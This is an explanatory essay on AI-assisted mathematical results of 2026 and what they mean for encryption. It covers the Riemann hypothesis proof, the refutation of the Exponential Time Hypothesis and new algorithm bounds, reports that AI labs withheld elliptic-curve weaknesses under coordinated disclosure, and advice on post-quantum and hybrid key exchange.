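Riemann stated his conjecture in terms of the zeta function, which begins as the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Leonhard Euler had shown that this sum equals a product with one factor for each prime, so the function contains information about all the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers and look for the places where it equals zero. Apart from a regular set that mathematicians have long understood, each zero adds a wave to the count of primes, which makes the count drift above and below the estimate.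 Riemann conjectured that the zeros that add these waves all have real part 1/2, which would keep the waves as small as they can be.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) describes the proof as around 17 million lines of Lean code. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

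The same code proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes a similar claim about a family of functions related to zeta. Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis?* explains what this implies for primes grouped by remainder. For example, every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and about a quarter of primes have each ending. Under the generalised hypothesis, the number of primes up to x with each ending also differs from its estimate by only about the square root of x.

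### What the proof changes for RSA

Sophie Schmieg's short answer to what the proof means for cryptography is "nothing at all" (*The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography*, Key Material, 2026). The distribution of primes does matter when software creates an RSA key, because the software tests random numbers until it finds two primes. A 2,048-bit key needs two 1,024-bit primes. About one in 710 numbers of that size is prime, or one in 355 odd numbers, so the software finds them quickly.

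Mathematicians have known roughly how common primes are since 1896. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the estimate is accurate to about 150 significant digits, but that precision makes no difference to software that finds a prime in a few hundred tries on average. It doesn't help an attacker either. There are more than 2^1013 primes of 1,024 bits, and knowing the exact number wouldn't reveal which two the user had picked.

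The generalised hypothesis is more closely connected to primality testing, which checks whether a number is prime. Fermat proved that if p is an odd prime, 2^(p − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Dividing 2^3232 by 3,233, the earlier toy RSA number, leaves a remainder of 1,581, so 3,233 can't be prime. This shows that 3,233 has factors without revealing that they are 61 and 53, and everyone already knows that an RSA public number has two prime factors.

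Some composite numbers pass the test. For instance, 341 is 11 × 31, but 2^340 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 341. It fails if 3 is used instead of 2. In 1976 Gary Miller described a stricter test and proved that, if the generalised hypothesis is true, every composite number fails it for some fairly small starting number. Eric Bach later showed that, under the same hypothesis, trying starting numbers up to 2 × (ln n)^2 is enough to test a number n. For a 1,024-bit number, that limit is about a million.

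Real software chooses a few dozen starting numbers at random instead of trying a million, since Michael Rabin showed in 1980 that a composite passes each random trial at most a quarter of the time. A given composite has less than a one in 10^24 chance of passing 40 trials. Theorists needed the hypothesis until 2002, when Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found an efficient test that does not depend on it. Recht (2026), in *Your Bank Account Remains Secure*, contrasts primality testing with factoring, for which nobody has published an efficient method.

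### Why an attacker never needed the proof

A proof is useful in primality testing because if a program wrongly reports that a number is prime, nothing in its output reveals the mistake. But anyone can check a factorization by multiplying the factors together, so Cook's code-breaker could assume the hypothesis without proving it.

Code-breakers have worked this way for decades. In 1971 Daniel Shanks described a factoring method whose best guaranteed speed depends on a version of the generalised hypothesis. Anyone could have run it, but nobody would use it against a 2,048-bit key, because it would take about 2^410 steps. The number field sieve needs about 2^117 steps. It holds the factoring records, even though its running-time formula depends on other assumptions that nobody has fully proved.

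Cook's argument would hold even if a much more threatening theorem were proved. Factoring belongs to a class of problems in which both "yes" and "no" answers are easy to check. For example, the factor 53 proves that 3,233 has a prime factor below 60, and the full factorization, 53 × 61, proves that it has none below 50. Recht writes that problems of this kind tend to be easy to solve, and that one of the more plausible conjectures in complexity theory is that they all are. Trusting RSA means assuming that this conjecture is false.

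A proof that factoring is easy would show that an efficient method exists, but it might not give anyone a usable one. In 1973 Leonid Levin described a program that runs all possible programs side by side, giving more time to the shorter ones, and checks every answer. If a fast factoring program exists, Levin's is slower only by a fixed factor. But that factor doubles with every bit in the fast program's length, so for a program of 1,000 bytes it would be about 2^8000. An attacker trying to break RSA would therefore still have to find the fast program itself.

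The word "efficient" can also mislead here, because theorists use it for any method whose running time is polynomial. *从黎曼猜想证明到密码安全风险，AI距终极解密有多远* (刘, 2026) reports an interview in which the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy makes this point. A factoring method whose running time grew as the square of the key length could be devastating, while one whose running time grew as a very high power might take longer than human civilisation has left. For a 2,048-bit key, the square is about four million steps, and the tenth power is 2^110, barely fewer than the best known attack needs.

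Du Sautoy also gives the best reason not to dismiss the Riemann proof entirely. He says people wonder whether AI's progress on primes might produce insights that help break codes. A proof's methods can be more useful than the theorem it proves. But a method that helped break codes would be a new idea in Cook's sense, and nobody has published one that connects this proof to factoring.

### Has AI only confirmed what people believed?

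Cook contrasts a new idea with "confirmation that an old idea is correct". The Riemann hypothesis suits this contrast because nearly all mathematicians expected it to be true, but proving it still took new ideas. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, Alpöge steered the work from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Yates thinks this might be mathematics' equivalent of Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in a 2016 Go match and which human experts at first took for a mistake.

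AI has also shown that several famous conjectures were false. In May 2026, it disproved Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and guessed that the number grows only slightly faster than n. Experts called the AI's method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

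In July, Alpöge announced that an Anthropic model had helped him disprove the Jacobian conjecture, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. The conjecture, which was almost 90 years old, concerned when other polynomial formulas can reverse a set of polynomial formulas.

Breaking a cipher is more like disproving a conjecture than like proving the Riemann hypothesis. People who trust a cipher are conjecturing that no fast attack on it exists, and a single such attack would disprove that. The closest comparisons are therefore cases where AI found a faster algorithm than experts thought possible.

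### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The clearest of these cases concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a set of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and at least one of those switches must be in its named position. The task is to find out whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule. 许 (2026) notes in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that engineers and cryptographers can translate many practical problems into this form.

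Trying every setting doubles the work with each added switch. With an algorithm from 1985, each added switch multiplies the work by only about 1.618, and later algorithms do better. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo, who also described Minicrypt, and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a limit to this progress. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, on the hardest puzzles, no algorithm can get the multiplier below some number greater than 1. Theorists have based hundreds of results on it.

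On 26 October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that the hypothesis is false. Its algorithm counts all the solutions, and the multiplier gets arbitrarily close to 1 as the puzzle grows. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the running time that OpenAI checked in Lean as a polynomial factor times 2^(O(n(log log n)^2/√(log n))), where n is the number of switches. The exponent grows more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

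Anthropic published its own refutation a day later. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input". The model wrote about 14 million tokens, or word fragments, in the process. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

In Alkan (2026), *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*, Impagliazzo calls the result a shock and says most researchers expected stricter versions of the hypothesis to be disproved first. 许 reports that Impagliazzo found the first write-up OpenAI sent him completely unreadable, so he and other experts helped produce a clearer one.

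Cook knew about all this when he wrote his essay, having explained the result and linked to both companies' proofs a month earlier in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026). He could fairly call it "settling a conjecture", but the companies settled it by finding a faster algorithm for a problem that experts thought they understood. A cryptographic attack is also a faster algorithm, and researchers have already built on the companies' algorithm to get the theoretical attacks on elliptic curves and structured lattices described earlier.

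### Matrices, Fourier transforms and whole numbers

Multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, is one of the most common computer operations. The schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps for n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to blocks of a 1,024-by-1,024 matrix, his method takes about 282 million multiplications instead of 1.07 billion. It lowers the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2026 researchers had reduced the exponent to just above 2.37, according to *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026).

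In early October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for matrix multiplication with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Three weeks later, Shpilka (2026) gave an outside account of it in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent. 自由時報's *OpenAI宣稱解開半世紀數學難題！矩陣乘法指數確定為2.25* (2026) reports that this limit applies over every field.

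The faster method was a large advance, but experts had expected progress in that direction. The limit was a surprise because many researchers had believed that the exponent was 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that an exponent of 2 would let computers multiply matrices almost as fast as they could write down the entries. A comparable limit for factoring would help defenders by giving RSA a much firmer foundation, and du Sautoy lists a proof that factoring is inherently hard among the things AI might find.

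The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is just as widespread. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about n log n steps for n measurements. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes AI-generated algorithms, published by OpenAI on 6 October, that compute the transform and multiply n-digit whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found the first n log n method for multiplying whole numbers in 2019. Harvey wrote in an October note that experts widely believed n log n to be the best possible. In November OpenAI showed that, in the standard model, the Fourier transform takes about n × √(log n) steps and no fewer.

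The four results compare with expectations like this:

| Question | What most experts expected | What AI helped prove |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes |
| Does 3-SAT take exponential time? | Yes | No |
| What is the matrix multiplication exponent? | About 2 | 9/4 |
| Is n log n the limit for multiplying whole numbers? | Yes | No |

AI also made progress on a question closer to factoring. Until late November, Recht knew of a few game theory problems that, like factoring, had easily checked answers but no known efficient algorithm. An OpenAI paper dated 24 November supplied one. By Recht's count, only three such problems remain: factoring, discrete logarithms, and telling whether a tangled loop of string is knotted. Much of today's public-key cryptography depends on the first two being hard to solve.

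### Does it matter that the gains are asymptotic?

The best defence of Cook is that these results have very little bearing on problems of a realistic size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found that the version of OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm in the main text tries every setting whenever there are fewer than 2^(10^10) switches. The version in an appendix does the same on every puzzle with fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules.

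That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. Szeider says the algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in any computer's memory. Alkan cites a lower threshold of roughly 10^2389 switches, which is also far out of reach. His figure is very close to the point where the exponent in OpenAI's checked formula falls below n if the formula's unspecified constant is set to 1.

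The new algorithm would slow a code-breaker down. Someone could write the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle would need thousands of extra variables for the values the cipher calculates along the way. Trying every setting of those as well would take far longer than trying all 2^128 keys.

The other gains would be modest even if the new methods had no extra overhead. For a Fourier transform of a million measurements, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the transform would run at most about 4.5 times faster. An attack sped up that much would reduce its target's security by only about two bits. At n = 10,000, lowering the exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 would make matrix multiplication about three times faster. In practice, methods with record exponents often have so much overhead that programmers use simpler ones.

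This is a good reason to think that none of these results breaks encryption, but it is weak support for what Cook said about creativity, because an idea can be highly original and still useless on inputs of practical size. The 3-SAT algorithm surprised the people who knew the problem best. Its impracticality shows that an attack needs more than a good growth rate, but that is a different objection from Cook's.

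The asymptotic defence also does not apply to the July attack on HAWK. AI used a new idea to weaken a real scheme at the sizes its designers had proposed, though not enough to make breaking the full-size versions practical.

Cook was right that proving the Riemann hypothesis would not break any encryption, and the same is true of any theorem that an attacker could simply have assumed. His claim about creativity was already weak when he made it. A better argument would have been that a practical attack needs both a new idea and low overhead, at key sizes where specialists have spent decades making existing methods fast. Factoring may be especially resistant because, as Marlinspike argued, so many people have already looked for a shortcut. But by late November, Cook could no longer reasonably assume that AI could not supply the new idea.

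## Were AI labs holding back cryptography results?

Cook began his essay by noting that OpenAI's October list of 376 AI-generated mathematics papers included none on cryptography. Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, pointed out the gap on 22 October, after reading about it on Scott Aaronson's blog. The blog also relayed a hint from unnamed sources that the big AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their newest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

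Two labs have since admitted that they were withholding cryptographic results. It is less clear that the missing papers were good evidence of this.

### What the gap was worth

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. If 2% of the problems that OpenAI's models solved had been in cryptography, a random sample of 376 would contain none only about once in 2,000 tries. A rule of thumb called the rule of three leads to a similar conclusion. If a feature turns up in none of N cases, its true frequency is probably below 3/N, a limit that shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as Cook's 2011 post described. Finding no cryptography in 376 papers therefore puts its share below about 0.8%, whereas finding none in 37 papers would only put it below about 8%. These figures somewhat overstate the certainty, because papers come in clusters when one new method settles several related problems, as often happens.

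A low share isn't necessarily suspicious, though. A list of solved conjectures would contain little cryptography, because the big open question in that field is usually whether an attack exists, and a failed search for one rarely leads to a paper. Results that matter to cryptography can also be classified under other fields. OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which it published later that month, counts as complexity theory, but within weeks other researchers had used it to design theoretical attacks on elliptic curves and lattices. A company that wanted to suppress everything an attacker might use would have had a reason to withhold that result.

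So a lab with no secret break could easily have had no cryptography results to announce, and the chance of that may be higher than the 50% assumed in the earlier calculation. Suppose it is 60%, and imagine 1,000 cases, in 100 of which a lab has a secret break. The lab is then silent in 90 of those 100 cases and in 540 of the other 900. Given only the silence, the chance of a secret break is 90 in 630, or about 14%, instead of the earlier 17%. The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

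| Chance of silence from a lab without a break | Suspicion after silence, starting from 10% | Suspicion after silence, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 67% |
| 60% | 14% | 50% |
| 90% | 10% | 40% |

These numbers are invented, but they show that a reader's initial suspicion could easily matter more than the silence. In late November, a reader had reasons to start well above 10%. Claude had weakened HAWK in July for about $100,000, and since then AI had found algorithms that experts had thought impossible.

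The assumption that a lab with a break would usually keep quiet has some historical support. The IBM team that designed DES knew by 1974 about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers by tracking how differences between messages spread. IBM kept the technique secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics discovered it independently and published it around 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed the story in 1994. IBM is a fairly close comparison to an AI lab because it was a private company that took the government's advice about what to publish.

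### Two weeks in November

Anthropic had an unpublished result about the mathematics of encryption when Cook wrote. It had sent drafts of its lattice papers to several cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, and it published the papers on the 30th. During those two weeks, a growing number of people knew that the result existed.

Rumours were spreading by the weekend of 28 November. In *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026), Greg Otto of CyberScoop described the Guardian's story from that Saturday, which reported talk of significant findings at the leading labs but noted that no company had confirmed any. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase posted a response the same day, mentioning a rumour that somebody had found a polynomial-time method for factoring, which would be disastrous for RSA. Coinbase said that no public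 information supported the rumour and that it had seen nothing specific to suggest an immediate practical threat.

On Sunday, the day after Cook's essay, Otto reported the launch of CIRG. Steve Weis, a security engineer who works at Anthropic, had announced the group on X, which encouraged speculation. He then said that the group was independent of Anthropic and that he had not meant his post as a hint. CIRG's website linked to a "forthcoming statement", but the group had not said whether its work had anything to do with AI, how it would choose what to review, or whether it had any formal authority.

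CIRG's membership was a better clue than the missing papers. Its members serve in a personal capacity, and many specialise in lattices. They include Daniele Micciancio, Chris Peikert and Vadim Lyubashevsky, who did much of the early work on structured lattices. Schneier inferred from the names that the group expected results about public-key cryptography more than about symmetric ciphers. A specialist could also have guessed that lattices were involved. CIRG is independent of Anthropic but not entirely independent of the schemes it assesses, because Lyubashevsky helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

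Anthropic published the lattice papers late on Monday, and CIRG released its assessment with the same date, confirming that several members had seen the results two weeks earlier. This seemed to explain the rumours. People had heard that a lab had an unpublished attack, and the attack turned out to be theoretical and needed an impossible amount of computation. In *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026), Sam Sabin of Axios wrote that the earlier viral rumours had "proved overblown". By the time that article appeared on 2 December, the explanation was already in doubt.

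### The NSA's announcement

That Wednesday, the NSA (2026) told the owners of US national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It wrote that "Frontier SI companies" had told the government about recent discoveries that affect the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. SI presumably stands for superintelligence, since the agency's website lists a Super Intelligence Security Center. The NSA did not name the companies or the systems.

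Sabin noticed that the agency had also not said whether these discoveries went beyond what was already public. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, connected the announcement with the lattice papers, which Anthropic had published two days earlier. The timing made this a natural guess, but it fits the NSA's advice badly, because the papers had raised doubts about the long-term strength of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the schemes the NSA wanted everyone to adopt as fast as possible.

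Anthropic and OpenAI explained on 5 December that the government had been referring to weaknesses each company had found while testing unreleased models, and that these were unrelated to the lattice papers. So Anthropic had been keeping at least two sets of results to itself in November, and publishing the theoretical set had made the rumours about the other look exaggerated.

It is harder to tell how serious the weaknesses are, partly because officials described them differently to different audiences. In its announcement to the owners of sensitive systems, the NSA called the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a separate statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Office of the National Cyber Director, it said the advances do not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of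 the NSA Advisory*, pointed out that this wording does not rule out an attack that is already possible but that only a few organisations can afford.

The two companies wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". That could also be true if a very expensive attack were possible, because few members of the public have secrets worth a fortune to a foreign government. British officials were blunter. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), a collection of reactions, quotes a report in The Register that they had confirmed an undisclosed discovery but saw "no immediate threat". If they meant that literally, even a very expensive attack is not yet possible, but press officers may not have chosen the wording of these statements so precisely.

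Experts told the reporter Eric Geller that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption (*Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, Geller, 2026). That fairly described the public evidence. But the labs and the government held most of the relevant evidence, so the lack of public evidence was only mildly reassuring.

### On the record and off it

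By 8 December, people with very different knowledge had made claims about the withheld weaknesses.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| AI companies privately reported discoveries that affect some cryptography in use | US agencies, on the record |
| Anthropic and OpenAI each found weaknesses, which do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards | Both companies, on the record |
| Anthropic made its discovery in October, and OpenAI largely reproduced it in November | Unnamed sources |
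| The weakness is in a version of elliptic-curve cryptography and needs no quantum computer | Unnamed sources, and outsiders interpreting the NSA's advice |
| Somebody can already break a full-size key | Nobody on the record |

The dates come from a New York Times report. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) reports that the findings alarmed officials in the Trump administration, but classes the story as a rumour because its sources are unnamed. Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Found Flaw In Weaker Version of Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (2026) summarises the same Times report, so the two pages count as one piece of evidence.

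"Largely reproduced" also seems slightly at odds with the companies' statement that they found the weaknesses "separately". Both could be true if OpenAI heard that there was something to find but never saw Anthropic's method. An attack is much easier to find when a researcher knows it exists. If OpenAI had no such hint, two discoveries within about two months would suggest that other labs with similar models could make the same one soon.

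Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, is one of the few people to have spoken under his own name about a private briefing. Tsai quotes him as saying that it was "a big deal" and that people should assume it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The newspaper account mentions only elliptic curves. Prince's statement is poor evidence that anyone has found a problem with RSA, because he said he could not give all the details, and it is sensible to assume the worst about both systems even if only one has a new weakness.

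Valsorda based his reasoning on the advisory the NSA published with its announcement. In it, the NSA tells organisations to look for algorithms missing from its approved lists. Its examples include every elliptic curve except two larger ones, P-384 and P-521. RSA is not among the examples. He concluded that 256-bit curves are probably broken or significantly weaker than people thought. He also reasoned that the attack must be classical, since a new quantum algorithm would not be much of a threat without a big advance in quantum hardware, and the government did not mention one.

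Like Cook, Valsorda based part of his argument on what was missing. His argument about the curves has a weakness, because P-256 had been off the NSA's approved list since 2015 and would have been among the examples anyway. But he also quotes NSA advice about certificates on which other certificates depend. The NSA asks for 3,072-bit RSA or P-384, but a footnote allows 2,048-bit RSA for some older systems, even though it is usually rated weaker than P-256. If the NSA still trusted those ratings, it would have little reason to allow the weaker option while warning against the stronger one. The older equipment might support only RSA, which could explain the exception, but the footnote still makes a new problem with 256-bit curves more likely.

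Tsai also records that late on 2 December, eight companies issued a joint statement urging organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption as soon as possible. The signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI went on to announce that they had found weaknesses themselves.

The agencies and companies have left out the most important facts. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that none of them has identified the affected standards or explained whether the discoveries break those standards completely or only weaken some of the assumptions behind them.

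### Why a harmless result also produces silence

Security researchers usually warn the people who can fix a flaw before they tell the public, a practice called coordinated disclosure. For example, someone who finds a bug in a browser reports it to the company that makes it. The company writes a patch, and the finder publishes the details once users have had time to install it, often after about 90 days.

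If an encryption scheme has a mathematical flaw, engineers can't patch it and have to replace the scheme in every browser, server and payment terminal that uses it. Some of those machines will be difficult or impossible to update. Replacement can take years, so there is no obvious date when publishing becomes safe, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not set one. They have restricted access to the findings and say they consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when.

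A lab with a dangerous result will therefore keep quiet, but a lab with a harmless one will often do the same while outsiders check it, as Anthropic did for two weeks with the lattice papers. Even a lab with no result has a reason not to comment, because if it denied every false rumour, people would take its first refusal to comment as confirmation.

Anthropic did not respond when CyberScoop asked about the rumours that weekend. If the New York Times has its dates right, Anthropic then had a theoretical result awaiting publication and a more serious one that it intended to keep secret. Outsiders could not tell from its silence whether it had both results, one or neither.

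Coordinated disclosure also affects which results outsiders see. A lab can publish an attack at once if nobody depends on the target, as with HAWK and the seven-round version of AES, or if the attack is far too impractical to carry out, like the quantum algorithm for lattices. It is most likely to withhold attacks that threaten something people use. The published record on 28 November was therefore bound to look fairly harmless, whatever else the labs had found.

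Both companies say they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. If those safeguards work, independent researchers will publish fewer AI-assisted attacks. A lack of published attacks may then become even less informative, because it could simply mean that the safeguards blocked the models' help.

Organisations' actions can be more revealing than their statements, particularly if those actions require a sacrifice. Valsorda noticed that the NSA now allows a key exchange that combines ML-KEM with a 256-bit curve, because that option is already widely available. This went against all its previous recommendations, and he took it as a sign of the agency's urgency. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. They would probably not go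 to that much trouble over a harmless finding, although quantum computers give them another reason to hurry.

### What Cook got right

Cook reported speculation that AI labs had cryptography results too dangerous to publish. He doubted a different claim, that a lab had found a way to break public-key cryptography. A lab could easily have a result too dangerous to publish that doesn't break public-key cryptography.

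The speculation was almost certainly correct about at least one lab, which already had its result when Cook wrote his essay. Anthropic and OpenAI have not given exact dates, but they described discoveries made "in recent months" and said they had been working with the government since reporting them. Files on the NSA's announcement page are dated 1 December, three days after the essay. The agency is unlikely to have received the findings, assessed them and written its advice in that time.

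His doubt about a break may still prove justified, since nobody has publicly demonstrated one on a full-size key. If the speculation about 85 bits of security for a 256-bit curve is right, whether a break is feasible depends on the attacker. Breaking one key would take about 32 times as many steps as the very well-funded attacker imagined earlier could run. That is out of reach for a criminal gang but perhaps not for a large government. Cook's argument about new ideas doesn't help much in judging whether labs were holding back results, because it concerns only whether AI could find an attack.

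The speculation that AI labs were holding back cryptography results is more credible than the evidence that seemed to support it, which was the lack of cryptography papers on OpenAI's October list. If the unnamed sources are right, OpenAI reproduced the weakness in November, weeks after its list of 376 papers appeared, so a wish to hide that weakness can't explain the gap. OpenAI might have been hiding something else, but no public evidence suggests it. The timing fits Anthropic better, since it reportedly had its result in October.

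On 16 October, Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had traced the seeds behind NIST's elliptic curves. Anthropic was therefore using unreleased models to study those curves in the same month that it reportedly found the weakness. The two projects may have been unrelated, but the announcement gave some indication of what the labs were studying. Cook listed his own post about the seeds as related reading at the end of his essay.

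## What follows for those who choose encryption?

Cook's essay gives no advice, but if he is right that methods that scramble data are safer from AI than those built on mathematical problems, the people who run websites, banks and messaging apps can keep using AES-256 and SHA-256 and should worry mainly about their public-key schemes.

Every public-key option carries some risk. A large quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic curves, and elliptic curves reportedly have a new weakness too. Their main replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, both depend on structured lattices, so one discovery could weaken both key exchange and signatures. ML-KEM is also the only post-quantum standard for key exchange that NIST has finished, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

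### Why waiting is expensive

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a better attack or a quantum computer arrives. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA warned in its December statement that adversaries are already doing this.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for 20 years. If it stops using elliptic curves at the end of 2027, the last vulnerable message stops being sensitive in 2047. If it takes until the end of 2032, a quantum computer built in 2050 would expose messages from 2031 and 2032 that are still sensitive. Changing the encryption after that would not protect those messages, because an eavesdropper would already have recorded them.

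Replacing signatures is less urgent. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the key, so a bank that replaces its signature scheme in time loses nothing. Ryan says this difference is why ML-KEM has spread faster than ML-DSA. Cars, satellites and similar machines are exceptions because they may use a factory-installed key to check software updates for decades.

An executive order from June requires the most important US systems to have post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031. NIST's October transition report deprecates RSA and elliptic curves of every approved size after 2030, according to Ivezic (2026), in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. These deadlines are short for the field, where new algorithms have historically taken 10 to 20 years to integrate, according to a NIST estimate cited by AI Frontiers.

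Attackers can also record traffic that only ML-KEM protects, and they could decrypt it later if someone discovers a weakness in module lattices while the data is still sensitive. That is a reason to add a second layer of protection, but it doesn't justify staying with elliptic curves alone.

### What CIRG and Trail of Bits advise

CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography despite Anthropic's lattice algorithm. It reasons that delay would keep people on systems that a far smaller quantum computer could break.

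It also advises anyone adopting NIST's standards to choose the highest security level each application can support. For ML-KEM, that means a public key of 1,568 bytes instead of 800, a difference that is negligible on a laptop but could matter on a small sensor. The NSA already requires the largest versions, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, in national security systems. A higher level protects well against attacks that remove some bits of security, but it would help much less against a fast polynomial-time attack.

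Ryan, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, gives people who already use lattice schemes simpler advice: "Right now, do nothing." He thinks people who rush to change keys or settings are more likely to expose data through a mistake than through Anthropic's algorithm. In the long term, he says, they should prepare to change key sizes or algorithms if the standards bodies tell them to.

The two sets of advice are compatible, because CIRG's sentence about security levels is for people adopting the standards and Ryan's advice is for people who have already adopted them. Ryan's advice does not reassure anyone still using RSA or elliptic curves alone. He wrote it on 1 December, before NIST had commented, and expected the standards bodies to need weeks or months. Two days later, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.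 It also said that cryptographers urgently need to re-evaluate their projections, given how capable AI tools are becoming.

### Why a hybrid survives one failure

CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes with different mathematical foundations. Suppose Alice and Bob run two key exchanges, one with an elliptic curve and one with ML-KEM, and each produces a secret digit from 0 to 9. If the curve produces 7 and ML-KEM produces 5, they add the digits and keep the last digit of the total, 2, as their key.

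An eavesdropper who breaks only the elliptic curve learns its digit, 7. But the ML-KEM digit could still be anything from 0 to 9, so the key could be too. Someone who breaks only ML-KEM can't work out the key either. Real software uses 256-bit secrets and feeds both into a hash function instead of adding them, but an attacker still needs both to get the key.

In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on some real browser connections, always alongside an elliptic curve. When researchers broke SIKE three years later, anyone who had recorded those connections still had to break the curve to read them.

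Adding a curve makes keys only slightly larger. The most common hybrid on the web adds a 32-byte elliptic-curve key to a 1,184-byte ML-KEM key. The main objection is that more code gives programmers more chances to make mistakes. A hybrid signature scheme is secure only if the software requires both signatures to be valid. If it accepts either one, an attacker needs to break only the weaker scheme.

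Ivezic argues in *A New Classic McEliece Distinguisher Undercuts Generic Decoding* (2026) that an elliptic curve also gives recorded traffic less protection than it seems to, because anyone with a quantum computer large enough to attack lattices could break the curve too, using Shor's algorithm. He prefers to combine two post-quantum schemes from different families. The VPN company Mullvad has done this by default on desktops since January 2025, using ML-KEM and Classic McEliece, the modern version of McEliece's 1978 scheme. The table compares the two kinds of hybrid.

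| What an attacker can break | Curve with ML-KEM | Classic McEliece with ML-KEM |
|---|---|---|
| Elliptic curves only | Secure | Secure |
| ML-KEM only, with an ordinary computer | Secure until someone builds a large quantum computer | Secure |
| Elliptic curves and ML-KEM | Broken | Secure |

If the reports about elliptic curves are right, the curve in today's hybrids already provides less backup protection than its designers intended. It still adds some, because an attacker would have to break both the curve and ML-KEM.

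A hybrid can have more than two parts. *Hybrid KEM in the IKEv2* (2025), a draft specification for a protocol that many VPNs use, describes a framework that allows up to seven additional key exchanges. NIST's deadlines don't rule out hybrids. According to Ivezic, NIST's transition report confirms that products with hybrid key exchange have a way to pass US government validation.

### What the alternatives cost

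CIRG strongly recommends that NIST and other bodies standardize more public-key schemes of diverse designs, even if they are less efficient. In a post-quantum key exchange, one side sends a public key and the other replies with a ciphertext that carries the secret. The table lists sizes for the smallest version of each scheme, which is meant to be about as strong as AES-128.

| Scheme | Mathematical basis | Public key, bytes | Ciphertext, bytes | Total |
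|---|---|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM-512 | Structured lattices | 800 | 768 | 1,568 |
| HQC | Error-correcting codes | 2,241 | 4,433 | 6,674 |
| FrodoKEM-640 | Unstructured lattices | 9,616 | 9,752 | 19,368 |
| Classic McEliece | Error-correcting codes | 261,120 | 96 | 261,216 |

The HQC figures come from Project Eleven's *PQ Crypto Registry* and from Open Quantum Safe, which maintains post-quantum software. They could change before NIST finishes the standard.

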